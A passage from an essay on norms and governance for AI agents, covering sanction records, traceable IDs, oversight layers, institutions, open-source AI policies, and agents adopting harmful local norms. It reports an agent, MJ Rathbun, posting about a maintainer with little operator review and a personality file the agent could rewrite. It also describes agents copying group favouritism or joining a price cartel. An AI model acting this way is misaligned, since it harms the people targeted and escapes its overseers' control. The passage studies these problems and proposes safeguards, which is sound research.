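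Records of sanctions should describe both what the offender did and the norm it broke. If the manufacturer records only that the supplier "overcharged", it presents its own norm as a fact. If it writes "asked for 90 where we expected an equal split at 80", a buyer with a different norm can ignore the entry. The entry should also identify the right offender. Copies of one model can behave differently, so it would be unfair to blame them all. But an operator can escape a bad record by starting a new copy unless the ID can be traced to a person. Making IDs traceable threatens people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

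IDs are of little use until other parties recognise them, but an oversight layer, which flags risky actions and lets a person step in, works even if only one operator adopts it. Such a layer could have held back the post about Shambaugh, though the operator might not have read the post first, given that their usual reply to the agent was "you respond, dont ask me".

Ruan thinks agents also need institutions that define acceptable conduct and settle disputes. He derived 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs to last, and found at most 19 per cent of them in OpenClaw's surroundings. Technical functions were the best covered, while governance and shared values were nearly absent. A different theory would produce a different list, and a missing function doesn't prove harm. Ruan's argument for acting early is stronger, because rules are easier to introduce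 before habits settle. He concedes that deceptive agents will treat any institution as an obstacle, so institutions must be able to enforce their rules.

Open-source projects already do some of this on a small scale. Their maintainers write rules, enforce them and change them. About half of the dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked had been revised at least once. Shambaugh wrote his public reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents that come across the page. Those agents can learn from it which behaviour the project refused and why, which is more than they could learn from the firing records of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents.

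### One standard or many?

Common standards would spare agents much of the work of learning each community's rules. Hora and colleagues found no shared convention for disclosing AI use, so the makers of coding agents have no common standard to design for, and well-meaning contributors can break rules by accident. A community gives up little by accepting a common standard when the choice is arbitrary, such as the wording of a line in a commit message.

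Other local norms serve a purpose that an outsider may not see. A general rule to accept any code that makes a program faster would have favoured MJ Rathbun, but matplotlib would have lost a way to train new contributors. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions should serve what people value without imposing one vision of a good life. It warns that simple shared measures could squeeze out differences in what people value. For instance, a social media platform reduces a person's wish for connection to a count of daily users and then to a revenue figure.

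Uniformity has practical risks too. Hammond and colleagues point out that similar agents can all fail at once, and a shared rule about prices might make it easier for sellers to collude.

Diversity in norms can also be harmful. A community doesn't bear the losses of the outsiders it turns away, and a rule justified as protecting quality may only protect insiders. An agent would need to know the reason for a rule to tell which it does. Edelman and colleagues argue that neither preference rankings nor unstructured text represents such reasons reliably. They propose more structured models of values, but acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical.

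A reasonable compromise is to standardise how communities publish their norms and let them decide the content. Projects could keep their AI rules in the same place and format, and negotiating agents could state how they divide gains before they name a price. In the example, this would prevent the false charge of cheating in the second step, though the companies would still disagree about the 10.

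### Agents that fit in too well

An agent that can adapt to any community may also adapt to a bad one, because normative competence doesn't involve judging whether the group is right. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to enforce a pointless taboo along with a useful one, and most of the models in Chen's experiments copied their group's favouritism.

Suppose a seller's agent enters a market where the other agents keep prices high and punish any agent that charges less. A newcomer with good normative competence will soon learn this rule and follow it. It would pass a test like NormGym even though it had joined a cartel.

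One safeguard is to set some limits that local influence can't change, such as the law and the developer's own prohibitions, and let the agent adapt within them. MJ Rathbun's personality file, by contrast, gave the agent permission to change the file itself. But somebody has to choose the limits. The agent will reject harmless customs just because they are unfamiliar if the limits are too broad, which recreates the original clash, and harmful norms will get through if they are too narrow. The limits also have to cover how the agent enforces norms on others, since it might refuse to cheat customers but still report a rival for being honest.

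No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents resist harmful and harmless norms equally. Researchers could adapt NormGym to test this. One community might require everyone to leave by the left door, while another might require orange agents to stop blue ones from leaving, with the same penalty for disobedience in both. If a newcomer followed both rules equally readily, researchers could gradually lower the penalty to see when, if ever, the newcomer stopped blocking blue agents.
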